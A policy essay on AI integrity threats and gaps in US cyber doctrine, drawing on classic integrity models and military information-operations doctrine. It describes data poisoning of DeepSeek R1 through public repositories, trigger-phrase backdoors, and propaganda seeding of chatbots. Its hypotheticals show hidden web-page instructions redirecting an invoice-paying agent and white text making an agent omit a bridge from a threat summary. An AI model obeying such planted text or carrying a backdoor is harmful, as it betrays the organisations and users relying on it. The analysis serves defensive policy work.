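# AI threats to information integrity in national cyber doctrine

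## What information integrity means and what a cyber doctrine does

A national cyber doctrine is the set of strategies, military guidance and agency mandates that a state uses to decide what counts as an attack on computer systems and who should respond. Critics say these doctrines focus on intrusion, meaning unauthorised access to a computer system, and so overlook attacks that corrupt information without breaking into a system. Artificial intelligence strengthens this criticism because much of an AI system's behaviour depends on text that outsiders can write.

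A thief who breaks into an AI company's servers may copy the weights of its best model, the billions of numbers that the model acquired in training and that make it work. A US company can report this to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates both computer break-ins and trade secret theft. Someone can also change how a company's next model behaves without touching its servers, by posting text on a public website that the company later collects as training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the finished model had a weakness that let users get past its safety rules. The repositories were on the American site GitHub, where anyone may post, and it is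 hard to say which agency DeepSeek should have called.

### Three properties that computer security protects

Security specialists call confidentiality, integrity and availability the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people cannot see information, integrity means that information has not been improperly altered, and availability means that a system works when its users need it. Congress wrote all three into the U.S. Code as the aims of federal information security. The Code's definition of integrity covers guarding information against improper modification or destruction and ensuring its authenticity, so that a reader can trust who produced a record.

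Banerjee and Aarne give an AI example of a threat to each property. Their example for confidentiality is the theft of model weights. For availability, it is a denial-of-service attack, which swamps a data centre until legitimate users cannot get through. For integrity, it is a backdoor, where someone trains a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger phrase and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. They judge the three properties to be protected to very different degrees. An outage costs a company revenue at once, so companies have a market incentive to protect availability. The research organisation RAND has a defensive framework for confidentiality, but companies have only partly put it into practice. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity.

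The security technologist Bruce Schneier draws on history to make a similar argument in *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025). He argues that the early internet addressed how to keep a network available when parts of it fail, that privacy became the concern later, and that integrity is the problem now. Computer scientists had formal models of integrity by the 1970s, but these influenced practice less than models of secrecy did.

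Definitions of an integrity attack on an AI system vary in breadth. Banerjee and Aarne mean secret or unauthorised modification of the model, its training data or the systems that train and run it. Schneier's definition is broader. In a passage reproduced in a Japanese blog post, text.baldanders.info's *Integrity が問われる時代* (2025), Schneier includes any manipulation of the training data, the model, the input, the output or the feedback that flows back into the model. This covers attacks that can work without altering any of the victim's files, such as putting stickers on a road sign to fool a self-driving car, or prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if its user had given them.

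Engineers can check whether someone has swapped a model's weights for a poisoned set by comparing the weights with a signed record, the defence Banerjee and Aarne favour. This check cannot detect data poisoning, in which an attacker places material in the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants, because the weights are then exactly the ones that the company's own training produced. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), integrity also requires that people can verify every transformation of the data over its life. Training does not currently meet that standard. Banerjee and Aarne note that it is difficult to trace a model's bias back to particular training examples.

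### Integrity of public information

In politics, information integrity instead means that people can find reliable information and debate without covert manipulation. The World Economic Forum's *Why cybersecurity and information integrity are two sides of the same coin* describes a cybersecurity community that concentrates on technology and an information-integrity community that concentrates on psychology, such as why some audiences believe a misleading story. The Forum argues that both face the same spectrum of risk, because the same criminals and states combine technical attacks with deception, often in a single campaign.

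Mazurczyk, Lee and Vlachos (2023), in *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI*, go further and argue that disinformation is itself a cyber threat. Scams, extortion and theft acquired online versions that reach more victims at less risk to the criminal, and they say disinformation is following the same path. They propose fighting it as network engineers fight intruders, with layers of defence at the social network, the internet provider, the user's device and the user. They cite spam as a precedent, because decades of research reduced it from a major threat to a lesser one.

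The precedent is weaker than it looks because internet companies, in the provider's layer, block verified disinformation domains, and someone must first decide what counts as disinformation. An engineer can check a record against the version its owner authorised, but a public debate has no authorised version. Banerjee and Aarne face this difficulty when they discuss political bias in AI models. They rank a model with a systematic political slant as the least worrying kind of subverted model, since evaluators can expose the slant by repeatedly asking political questions. Yet they expect government assessments of bias to become politicised, because people disagree about what neutral means. In *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security*, Huang and Zhu (2023) keep the engineers' vocabulary but propose a distinct triad for attacks on human thinking, which at least acknowledges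 that protecting thinking differs from protecting data.

AI still connects information integrity with cyber security, because a chatbot is both a computer system and a place where people look up political facts. The "Flagstaff Post", for example, looks like a local American newspaper but is a front for Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports on tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its analysts write prompts while posing as ordinary users, such as a voter looking for information. In July 2024, four months before a US presidential election, they found that ten leading chatbots repeated Storm-1516's false stories 31.75 per cent of the time. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which sells AI companies a product to counter this problem, but the intention behind sites like the Flagstaff Post is not in doubt. At a roundtable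 in Moscow in January 2025, the Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

When a voter receives such an answer, information integrity is lost in the political sense, but it is less clear whether it is lost in the engineering sense. Nobody altered a record, since the false page contains what its publisher wrote. If the page entered the chatbot's training data, the case arguably falls under Banerjee and Aarne's definition. If the chatbot found the page through a live web search, only Schneier's wider definition covers it. Sadeghi describes chatbots citing propaganda sites directly, which suggests that live search accounts for at least some of the cases.

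Newer evidence makes the danger look smaller. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, and put them to six chatbots with web access in mid-July 2026. The chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, although the AI summaries that some search engines show above their links did worse than the links themselves. The test was strict because NPR counted muddled answers as failures. But it was only in English, which probably made the chatbots look better, since NewsGuard had found them weaker in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. The newer and older tests used different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't reliably measure progress.

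Chatbots have a large audience. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots. About 42 per cent of those users, or roughly one adult in five, said they searched for information with them. McQue also reports that chatbots get voting facts wrong. Some of those errors may have no attacker behind them, which would leave an agency whose job is to pursue attackers with nobody to pursue.

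### What strategies, doctrines and mandates do

In a national cyber strategy, a government ranks threats, sets aims and decides which departments should lead. The strategy steers attention and budgets. In most democracies it cannot create a criminal offence or give an agency new power over private citizens, because that takes legislation.

Military doctrine has a narrower audience. Senior officers use it to tell commanders what a type of operation is for, what to call it and which units carry it out. Its definitions determine who trains for which task. If officers define cyber operations by the networks on which they take place, a commander who wants to counter a false story must turn to another part of the force.

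An agency mandate is the law or order that gives an organisation its job. It defines the agency's duty, grants powers such as demanding records or imposing fines, and sets limits. A government can call foreign manipulation a grave threat in its strategy without giving any agency a mandate to act on it.

Governments often assign responsibility for a threat after something has gone wrong. In January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, the US Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure, which brought voting machines and registration databases into its existing protective work. The designation covered equipment, buildings and databases, but not the news that voters read. Other threats need no new act because officials can apply an old law to them. Prosecutors can use the federal law against trade secret theft when someone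 steals model weights, although Congress did not have model weights in mind when it passed the law.

### Three tests of responsibility

A responsible body is an organisation with a named duty to deal with the threat, the legal power to act, and the means to notice the event. A threat is unowned if any of these is missing. An agency with a duty but no power can do little more than publish warnings. A police force may have ample power to prosecute but no instruction to look for cases. An agency with both duty and power will learn of an attack from news reports if it has no sensors of its own and nobody is required to report attacks to it.

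The theft of model weights is covered reasonably well. The FBI is responsible for dealing with it, and the prosecutors it works with have criminal statutes they can use. Detection is the weak point, since the bureau largely depends on the company to notice the copying and report it.

Banerjee and Aarne find the law on poisoning unsettled even for an insider who corrupts a model. They write that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved, but to their knowledge no court has tested whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime statute, covers an employee who poisons a model through legitimate access. An outsider who poisons a model by posting on a public site has gained no access to the company at all. Poisoning is hard to detect even for the developer, because a backdoor can lie dormant through every evaluation and activate only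 in use. Most of Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations would improve detection: a centre under the Department of Homeland Security where AI developers and security agencies share intelligence, exercises in which government and private teams attack AI developers' defences, and new research programmes. The security frameworks they want from the National Institute of Standards and Technology would be voluntary, so a developer could ignore them without breaking the law.

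Bodies other than security agencies can be responsible, and several can share the responsibility. An election commission, a media regulator or the AI developer itself would qualify if the law gave it the duty and the power to act and it could observe the event.

### The thesis in premises

The charge that cyber doctrine mishandles these threats runs as follows.

1. Cyber doctrines act on intrusions.
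2. Many AI attacks on integrity involve no intrusion.
3. So nobody is responsible for those attacks.
4. So states should change who is responsible for what.

The U.S. Code does not fully support the claim that cyber doctrines act on intrusions. In it, Congress defined a federal information security incident as an occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. This definition does not require a break-in. If American doctrine is breach-centred, meaning that it acts only after an intrusion or a disclosure of data, the cause must lie in other laws, in the strategies or in how officials apply the definition. The phrase "without lawful authority" may exclude text posted on a public website, since posting it is usually lawful.

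Some poisoning attacks involve no intrusion, but they may succeed less often than attacks by insiders. An outsider can poison the public data that developers use for the first stage of training, but cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". Later training relies mostly on private data, which generally only an insider can poison. Their report opens with a scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives steal employees' credentials, learn from inside how the company filters its data, and then flood public repositories with text that the filters will miss. Even an agency that watched only for intrusions would have had a chance to stop them.

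Even if cyber doctrines act only on intrusions and many attacks involve none, a state body outside the doctrine may pass all three tests and so be responsible for responding to them.

Not every threat that lacks a responsible agency needs one. A democracy may deliberately leave political speech unsupervised. The harm may be modest, as NPR's results suggest for chatbots and foreign propaganda, or there may be a cheaper remedy. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers on such questions once they enter its training data. That remedy depends on publishers and AI companies and requires no new mandate.

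## Why computer security put secrecy first

The preference for secrecy began with paper files. In the late 1960s American defence contractors were asking the Pentagon how one computer could safely handle classified and unclassified work at the same time. In the most extreme case, a single machine was used for the secret design of a fighter aircraft and also served some 1,500 terminals for commercial customers in unprotected areas. Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, led a study group on the question that reported in 1970, and he describes its work in *Computer Security Policy Issues* (1987). Its members worked in government or knew the defence agencies well, and nobody represented commercial users. They concluded that computer specialists would never persuade the government to reorganise its classified files, so they copied the rules of the paper system into the machine. Those rules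 did little except control who could hold a document, so the group's report concentrated on access.

### No reading up, no writing down

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) put such rules into mathematical form. Bell and LaPadula worked at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, on a project for the US Air Force. They were interested in security "in the usual military and governmental senses", and they defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information. A cleared clerk who typed false figures into a file would not have caused a compromise under that definition.

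Their model has subjects, which are running programs that act for a user, and objects, which are mostly files. Each carries a security level made up of a rank (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) and a set of compartments, such as NUCLEAR. One level is at least as high as another if its rank is at least as high and its set includes every compartment in the other's set. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, explains the two rules that came out of this work:

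- No reading up: a program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's.
- No writing down: a program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.

The ban on writing down guards against untrustworthy programs, since the Pentagon already trusts people with top-secret clearance to write unclassified memos. Landwehr illustrates the difference by comparing a program with a pencil. A pencil cannot copy a document without its owner's knowledge, but a program that displays a document may contain hidden code, written by somebody else, that copies the text into a file the code's author can open. If the program cannot write below its own level, that author cannot open the copy.

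The rules do not stop bad information from moving up to higher levels. An unclassified program cannot read a top-secret file, but it may add lines to one, because the file's level is higher than its own. The rules also forbid some harmless acts. Declassifying a document means writing its contents to a lower level, so designers had to exempt certain "trusted" programs from the ban on doing so. Landwehr mainly criticized the model for ruling out many secure operations while giving designers little guidance on which programs to exempt.

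### Biba's reversal

In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba gave the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs might need to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency. No single secrecy label can both allow wide reading and restrict changes this way. Biba therefore gave every program and file a second label, an integrity level, based on how much damage sabotage would do.

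Biba separated direct sabotage from indirect sabotage, and compared them to a knife attack and to poison in someone's food. An attacker can overwrite a file, or can leave a false file where a trusted program will read it. Data poisoning and prompt injection both resemble the poisoned food. To stop indirect sabotage as well as direct, Biba turned the Bell-LaPadula rules upside down. Write i(s) for the integrity level of a program s, and i(o) for that of a file o. The policy that Biba called strict integrity then has two main rules:

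- No reading down: s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).
- No writing up: s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

If a program s reads file A and then writes to file B, the rules require i(B) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(A), so B's level cannot be higher than A's. The same holds for a longer chain of programs and files, because no step can raise the level. Information from a level 0 file therefore cannot reach a level 3 file.

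Biba also proposed a low-water-mark rule, under which a program may read anything but falls to the level of the least trusted thing it has read:

new i(s) = min(old i(s), i(o))

The ban on writing up then applies to the new level, and the guarantee about chains still holds. But Biba saw that a program could disable itself by reading the wrong file, because it would lose the right to alter files it needs, and only a restart would restore its level.

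Biba's ring policy is looser. It lets a program read anything and keep its level, so the program itself must check whatever it reads. Biba also described an audit version of the low-water mark, which blocks nothing but records the lowest level of information that could have influenced each file.

### Clark and Wilson on fraud and error

Integrity levels suit an organisation with ranks. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney started from company bookkeeping instead. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that businesses care about disclosure, but more about fraud and error. It drew enough attention that 38 specialists met that October to examine it. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the paper along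 with the workshop's findings.

The Pentagon worried about a well-funded foreign opponent, while a business, as Ware observed, worries mainly about its own staff. An embezzler is usually authorised to use the accounting system, so a clearance does not help against one. The company has to control what its authorised employees can do to the books, and Clark and Wilson designed their model to do this.

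Clark and Wilson divided data into constrained data items, which the rules protect, and unconstrained data items, such as whatever a user types in. A company's ledger and stock list would be constrained. Only a transformation procedure may change a constrained item. This is a program that people have certified to take the data from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, the program debits one account and credits another by the same sum, or else does nothing. A transformation procedure may also accept unconstrained data, but it must either turn the data into a valid constrained item or reject it. Verification procedures check that the constrained items are valid and agree with the outside world, much as an auditor counts the boxes in a warehouse.

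Separation of duty means that no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone. In purchasing, one employee requests the goods, another issues the purchase order, a third records the delivery and a fourth authorises payment, so a thief needs accomplices. To enforce this, the computer keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. The Defense Department's 1983 standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, used only pairs of subjects and objects, such as a user and a file, and left out the procedure.

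The workshop participants judged the model a useful first approximation that was neither completely consistent nor complete. One group doubted that the proof behind it would hold for "any but toy systems". They were more confident that it could coexist with military rules. Earl Boebert of Honeywell showed them that a machine the company was developing to exceed the Orange Book's requirements could also enforce the Clark-Wilson rules.

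Ware thought the contrast between armies and companies was too simple. The armed forces also run payrolls, warehouses and hospitals, and in peacetime the main threat to those systems is fraud and waste by their own users. Ware wrote that for many defence systems, the integrity of the database mattered much more than control of access to it.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text, to pay invoices, and trusts it at level 3. That level is generous, because Biba assumed that someone had verified a program's behaviour before giving it a level, and nobody can yet do that for a large language model. The company's ledger, its list of suppliers' bank accounts and the program that sends money through the bank are also at level 3.

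One supplier posts invoices on its website, which is at level 0 because the company does not control what appears there. The agent opens the page and finds an invoice for $4,800. The page might also contain hidden instructions to send the money elsewhere. Attackers have used this trick on real AI assistants.

Under the low-water-mark rule, the agent's level becomes min(3, 0) = 0. It cannot write the payment into the ledger, because that would require 3 ≤ 0. It cannot start the bank program, because Biba let a program start only programs at or below its own level. It cannot even put a reminder in a staff calendar at level 2. But it can still read everything, including the list of bank accounts, and write to other places at level 0. Hidden instructions could therefore make it post the list on a public website without breaking any integrity rule. Preventing that would require the Bell-LaPadula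 ban on writing down.

Restarting the agent does not help much. A fresh copy is at level 3 again, but it has no memory of the invoice and must read it to pay it. If 50 invoices arrive from outside in a day, the agent can read all 50 but pay none of them. Biba's other two policies fail in different ways.

| Policy | May the agent read the page? | Level afterwards | May it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | No | 3 | Yes, but it cannot read the invoice |
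| Low-water mark | Yes | 0 | No |
| Ring | Yes | 3 | Yes, including to an attacker's account |

A company that lets an agent browse the web and make payments, with no check in between, has in effect chosen the ring policy and relies on the model alone to recognise hidden instructions.

A Clark-Wilson transformation procedure can solve this problem. The agent, now at level 0, writes a payment request containing only a supplier number, an order number and an amount. The procedure is an ordinary program that the company's staff have checked and certified to accept level 0 input. It rejects any request not in exactly that form. It then looks up the purchase order, for 40 chairs at $120 each, and the warehouse record, which shows that 40 chairs arrived. Since 40 × $120 = $4,800 and the order is unpaid, it sends $4,800 to the account on the company's own list and records the payment.

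If the hidden text had persuaded the agent to ask for $48,000, the procedure would have refused. If the text had supplied a different bank account, the agent could not have passed it on, because the request has no field for one. The agent remains at level 0, but its request rises to level 3 because the procedure has compared it with records that the web page could not influence. The procedure still breaks Biba's ban on reading down, so it is an exemption, like the trusted programs in Bell and LaPadula's model, and its safety depends on how well people checked it.

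The company could not replace those people with a second copy of the agent, because the same hidden text would probably mislead both copies. The workshop's participants wanted to divide duties among people whose motives and abilities differed as much as possible.

The procedure works because the company already has an order and a delivery record to compare with the invoice. If the supplier is new and its bank details appear only on its website, the company has nothing to check them against, and someone has to phone the supplier. The procedure also settles most of the decision, so the agent only reads untidy invoices and fills in three boxes. This is useful, but much less than companies hope for from agents.

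### Schneier's case for integrity

*The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (Ottenheimer and Schneier, 2025) argues that agents make integrity the central problem of security. Schneier's history of the internet runs from availability to privacy to integrity, and the paper adds that integrity was "largely lost along the way" as large platforms took over the web and nobody felt responsible for the truth of what circulated on them. An autonomous system may miss signs of a corrupted record that a person would sometimes notice, and make the damage far worse.

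Schneier took the argument further at a San Francisco security conference in March 2026. SC World's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that he said no company should give AI access to sensitive data without integrity, and that he called for a hard separation between content and command. This separation is hard to build into a language model because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. The payment procedure avoids the problem by putting the separation outside the model.

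The claim that integrity was neglected is only partly right. In the same talk, Schneier listed checksums, digital signatures and the undo button among the tools that protect integrity, and SC World notes that many of these methods date from the 1960s or 1970s. Engineers never stopped protecting data from corruption, but security policy for integrity lagged, both the rules about who may change what and the standards buyers could use to test products.

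Ottenheimer and Schneier's list of ten integrity failures also shows how broad their idea of integrity is. It includes the Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996 to a software overflow at a cost of $370 million, and a Mars probe lost because one program used pound-seconds and another newton-seconds. Six of the ten had no attacker, including a bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's conversations, which most specialists would call a failure of confidentiality. The other four involved hostile people. One was the SolarWinds attack of 2020, which began when Russian hackers broke into the process a software company used to package its updates. The other three were prompt injection, voice-cloning scams and the users who taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to repeat offensive messages.

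Schneier acknowledged the difficulty with another item on the list, the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. He asked, "Was this a cyber incident?", since there was no malicious actor, and answered that integrity failures that cause widespread harm are security failures. That may be sound advice for an engineer, but a government that adopted it would make its cyber agencies responsible for ordinary software bugs, and incident-reporting laws have to limit which failures count.

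### Were disclosures simply easier to count?

Secrecy may have come first because disclosures are easier to notice than alterations, rather than because of military influence. When a secret document appears in a newspaper, the disclosure is obvious, but an altered record may look exactly like a correct one. Landwehr gives this explanation some support, noting that changes to electronic records are harder to detect than changes on paper. The SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for 14 months.

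But Landwehr says much the same about copying. A spy has to take a paper document out of the safe to copy it, while a computer file stays where it was. Ware's evidence counts more strongly against the rival explanation, that people simply protected whatever they could measure. Ware wrote that a business can measure missing stock and funds in dollars, but the defence community cannot measure the loss of a secret very well. If the rival explanation were right, the early rules would have dealt with fraud.

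The timing also favours the military explanation. Ware's group was asked to protect classified information, and it chose to copy the rules for classified paper before 1970. Ware was writing about a study that bears Ware's name, but had little reason to invent the admission that it left out commercial users. Ottenheimer and Schneier's history starts too late to explain the choice, because the web arrived two decades afterwards.

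Visibility may do more to explain why the preference lasted. Breach-notification laws later required companies to report disclosures of personal data, which created a public count of disclosures but not of altered records. The government's buying power also mattered. Under the arrangement behind the Orange Book, manufacturers paid to develop secure products and the government tested them free of charge. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to build what the Pentagon wanted, and their other customers could buy the same products.

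Integrity is also harder than secrecy to turn into a rule, which neither explanation considers. A computer can enforce the ban on reading up by comparing two labels, without examining the document's contents. Biba's levels can work the same way, but they block the invoice agent along with the attacker. Letting the agent do its job requires a procedure that checks whether a payment is correct, and somebody has to write and certify one for every kind of transaction. An agency with a mandate to protect integrity would still need to know what makes each kind of transaction correct.

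The United States chose the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, to evaluate secure computers. By 1987 Ware had come to think it unfair, and perhaps unwise, to ask an agency devoted to intelligence and defence to serve business as well. Ware wanted a larger role for the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, and the Computer Security Act, signed in January 1988, gave it one.

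## How US military doctrine separated networks from persuasion

American military planners thought more about integrity when they considered attacking an enemy's information than when they wrote rules for their own files. In *Weapon Systems and Information War* (1976), a paper for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, the Boeing engineer Thomas Rona pointed out that missiles and aircraft had come to depend on outside signals such as commands and navigation references. An enemy who could jam or falsify those signals might not need to shoot the weapon down.

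M. A. Thomas, a professor at the Air Force Cyber College, traces what became of this idea in *Unleashing the U.S. Military's Thinking about Cyber Power*, published in War on the Rocks. Thomas explains that Rona used "information" as an engineer would, to mean any electrical, optical or acoustic signal that conveys the state of one part of a system to another, whether the receiver is a pilot or a circuit.

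The simplest attack Rona described was jamming the command link to an anti-aircraft missile. The most advanced was "misimprinting", in which one side sends the other a series of logical but misleading messages to teach it a way of making decisions that works against its own aims. Rona thought an enemy would often notice disruption but would find misimprinting very hard to detect. Data poisoning fits this description closely, although Rona was writing about commanders and weapons, not software that learns from text. Rona's main advice was to give every important mission several independent means of success, so that no single link would be worth attacking.

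### Information for people and machines

The Pentagon took up information warfare in a classified directive of 21 December 1992. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon 1992 Memo Detailed Information Warfare Strategy* (2014), the directive called for ways to exploit enemy systems and, where practical, "to corrupt those systems". Officials later replaced it with the Department of Defense's *Information Operations* (1996). Thomas suggests that they chose the milder name to bring in other agencies, and perhaps to calm fears that the Pentagon wanted to militarise the internet.

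In October 1998 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued joint doctrine, the guidance that applies to all the armed services together, on the subject. *Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* defined information operations as actions to affect an adversary's information and information systems while defending one's own. These operations targeted any process that depends on information, "whether human or automated", from decisions by the country's top leaders to the automatic control of power grids. Information warfare became the name for the same activity during a crisis or conflict.

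The defensive tools in the 1998 doctrine included both information assurance, which protects data and networks, and counterpropaganda. One group on a commander's staff, the information operations cell, was to coordinate them all, so on paper the same officers would have dealt with a corrupted database and a false rumour. The Pentagon's dictionary, which Thomas quotes, also defined information broadly, as "facts, data, or instructions in any medium or form" and as the meaning that a person assigns to data. The first part would cover a hidden instruction on a web page.

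The cell's remit may have been less balanced than it looks. In *Doctrinal Confusion and Cultural Dysfunction in the Pentagon Over Information and Cyber* (2020), Stanford cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin compares the definitions in successive joint publications and observes that the 1998 definition is remarkably similar to what the Defense Department now calls cyberspace operations.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Information Operations* (2006) dropped the term "information warfare" but kept machines as targets. Information operations were now meant to "influence, disrupt, corrupt, or usurp" an adversary's human and automated decision-making. Hackers and propagandists still worked under one heading, as officers were to combine five core capabilities: psychological operations, military deception, operations security (keeping one's plans hidden), electronic warfare and computer network operations.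 The first three had existed for centuries, while computer network operations were the newest.

### The split of 2012 and 2013

According to Thomas, by 2012 the Pentagon thought its concept of information operations was too broad. By then cyberspace also had its own organisation, US Cyber Command, which became operational in May 2010.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Information Operations* (2012) dropped the words "human and automated" from the definition of information operations, which now referred only to the decision-making of adversaries and potential adversaries. Much of the new doctrine concerned how to influence "target audiences". Cyberspace operations were no longer a core capability but one of fourteen capabilities a commander might draw on, alongside public affairs and meetings with important local people. A 2014 amendment did not change the definition.

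The 2012 doctrine still described the information environment as the people, organisations and systems that collect, process or act on information, so the two missing words do not prove that officers had stopped thinking about machines. Thomas also relies on the surrounding vocabulary. Data became "interpreted signals that reduce uncertainty or equivocality", which Thomas takes to imply a human reader, and the Pentagon removed the old definition of information from its dictionary. The wording suggests a focus on people, but it isn't conclusive, because engineers also measure information by how much uncertainty it removes.

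Ten weeks later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff published a separate doctrine for networks, *Cyberspace Operations* (2013). It acknowledged that officers had previously treated cyberspace operations as a subset of information operations, and defined them as operations whose main purpose was to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace. Some would support an attempt to influence an adversary, and others would be unrelated to influence. The two kinds of operation still overlapped, because a deception could travel over the internet.

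The 2013 doctrine treated integrity, in the engineering sense, as part of running networks. Its three missions were attacking through cyberspace, defending friendly parts of it, and running the department's own networks in a way that preserves the availability, integrity and confidentiality of data. It advised staff who could not trust the data on a network or a segment of it to stop using that part, and their superiors to tell them its status quickly, since distrust may spread to parts that work properly. This advice is sensible for a server that someone has tampered with, but much less useful when an AI model has learned from poisoned data, because the network that carries the model's answers is working correctly and there is no bad segment to avoid.

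### Two kinds of specialist

The 2012 doctrine also divided responsibility between commands. Special Operations Command was to integrate and coordinate military information support operations, which persuade foreign audiences. These were called psychological operations until 2011, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates changed the name because the old one suggested propaganda and brainwashing. Strategic Command, then Cyber Command's parent, was to advocate for electronic warfare and cyberspace operations.

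*Technology and Information Warfare* (Lin, 2021), testimony to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, described how differently psychological operations and the cyber commands were staffed. Most psychological operations personnel belonged to the Army, and most of those served in a reserve command. The cyber commands hired for technical skill. On 28 April 2021 Lin searched the federal government's jobs website for "cyber command" and found 87 listings, none asking for expertise in psychology. A search for "cyber" together with "psychology" or "psychological" found one post, for a specialist in training materials.

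This sample is thin because it covers a single day, and the website advertises civilian jobs, so it would miss uniformed specialists whom the Army had posted to Cyber Command. In the earlier article, Lin acknowledged that Cyber Command had at least a few such specialists and praised its first attempts to use cyber operations for psychological effect. Still, the evidence about authority supports the same conclusion. During the campaign against Islamic State, a brigadier general, or sometimes a more junior officer, could approve a strike on the group. An information operation needed approval from at least a major general, and one that used the internet or social media needed approval from the Pentagon.

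The services have meanwhile tried to reunite network operations and persuasion. Thomas describes a Navy organisation that groups cyberspace operations with cryptology, intelligence and oceanography, and Marine Corps groups that combine cyber, electronic warfare and information operations. The Air Force defines information warfare as affecting "adversary human and system behavior", which covers both of Rona's kinds of receiver. It created the Sixteenth Air Force in 2019 partly for this work, and officials said beforehand that the new organisation would also cover psychological operations. In February 2020 Lin searched the unit's website for "psychological" and found one reference, to a component that had conducted such operations in 1952. The search shows what the unit chose to advertise, but it is poor evidence of what the unit does in secret.

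The Army has changed its vocabulary more than once. In 2019 its cyber command wanted to become the Army Information Warfare Command. By the time Thomas wrote, the Army had moved away from "information warfare" and was developing "information advantage", which confusingly included conducting information warfare as one of its five tasks. DefenseScoop's *Army releases first doctrinal publication focused on information* (2023) lists five tasks more briefly: enable, protect, inform, influence and attack. Lin argues that changes like these make it harder to recruit and train the right people, because officers disagree about what the job is.

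### Automated systems return to the definitions

The narrowing did not last. In 2017 information became a "joint function", one of the basic groups of activity, such as intelligence and protection, that every operation needs. According to the foreword to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Concept for Operating in the Information Environment*, the chairman thought this important enough for an amendment outside the normal revision cycle. Lin reports that by October 2018 the function included support for friendly "human and automated decision-making". *Leveraging Information (in Military Operations)*, from the military reference publisher The Lightning Press, describes the function in the same terms.

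Joint Publication 3-04, on information, followed on 14 September 2022, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-13* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils new strategy for operating in the information environment* (2023) quotes the military's newer definition of the information environment, which concerns how "humans and automated systems derive meaning from" information and act on it. That fairly describes what a language model appears to do. The definition of operations in that environment also brings networks and persuasion back together, since it covers influencing foreign actors, attacking their networks and protecting one's own information.

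A year later the U.S. Army published *ADP 3-13*, a manual devoted to information. It makes information the responsibility of every commander, soldier and leader, rather than of technical specialists alone. Branches can no longer excuse themselves by saying that information is another branch's job. But the manual does not by itself give them the skills they lacked, and in practice no one may take on a duty that everyone shares.

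### A hidden line in a news story

Suppose an Army headquarters abroad uses an AI agent to read local news sites each morning and draft a summary of threats. An opponent who runs one of the sites adds an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reader to leave out reports about a certain bridge. People who open the page see an ordinary article, but the agent follows the instruction, and the commander's summary doesn't mention the bridge.

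A network defender who looks into this finds no stolen password or malicious program, only an agent that opened a public web page. An influence specialist finds no message to soldiers or local residents, because no human reader could see the text. One can infer that an AI system that reads text written for people, and then acts on it as a machine, falls outside both communities' responsibilities. Neither Thomas nor Lin draws this conclusion, which rests on the 2012 and 2013 definitions and the evidence about staffing.

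The definitions let the network side claim more than the inference implies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2013 doctrine says a cyberspace capability can be any "technique" designed to create an effect in or through cyberspace, which seems to include a hidden line of text. The doctrine also lists the content on which operations rely, meaning both data and applications, among the things needing protection. A cyber officer could therefore claim responsibility for the agent without new doctrine, and the commander has the power to switch it off.

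Noticing the attack is harder. Somebody who knows the language and cares about the bridge would have to compare the summary with the articles behind it. Intelligence or psychological operations staff are more likely to have that knowledge than network defenders, but they would have little reason to suspect the software unless a technical colleague had told them that it can follow instructions placed in a web page. For the military's own AI systems, then, the gap is mostly in detection and cooperation between specialists, and the charge that nobody has a duty to respond is weaker.

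Attacks on commercial chatbots are further from the military's remit. Under the 2013 doctrine, the Defense Department leads in protecting the defence industry, while the Department of Homeland Security leads on weaknesses in the nation's critical infrastructure. A company that sells a chatbot to the public might belong to neither.

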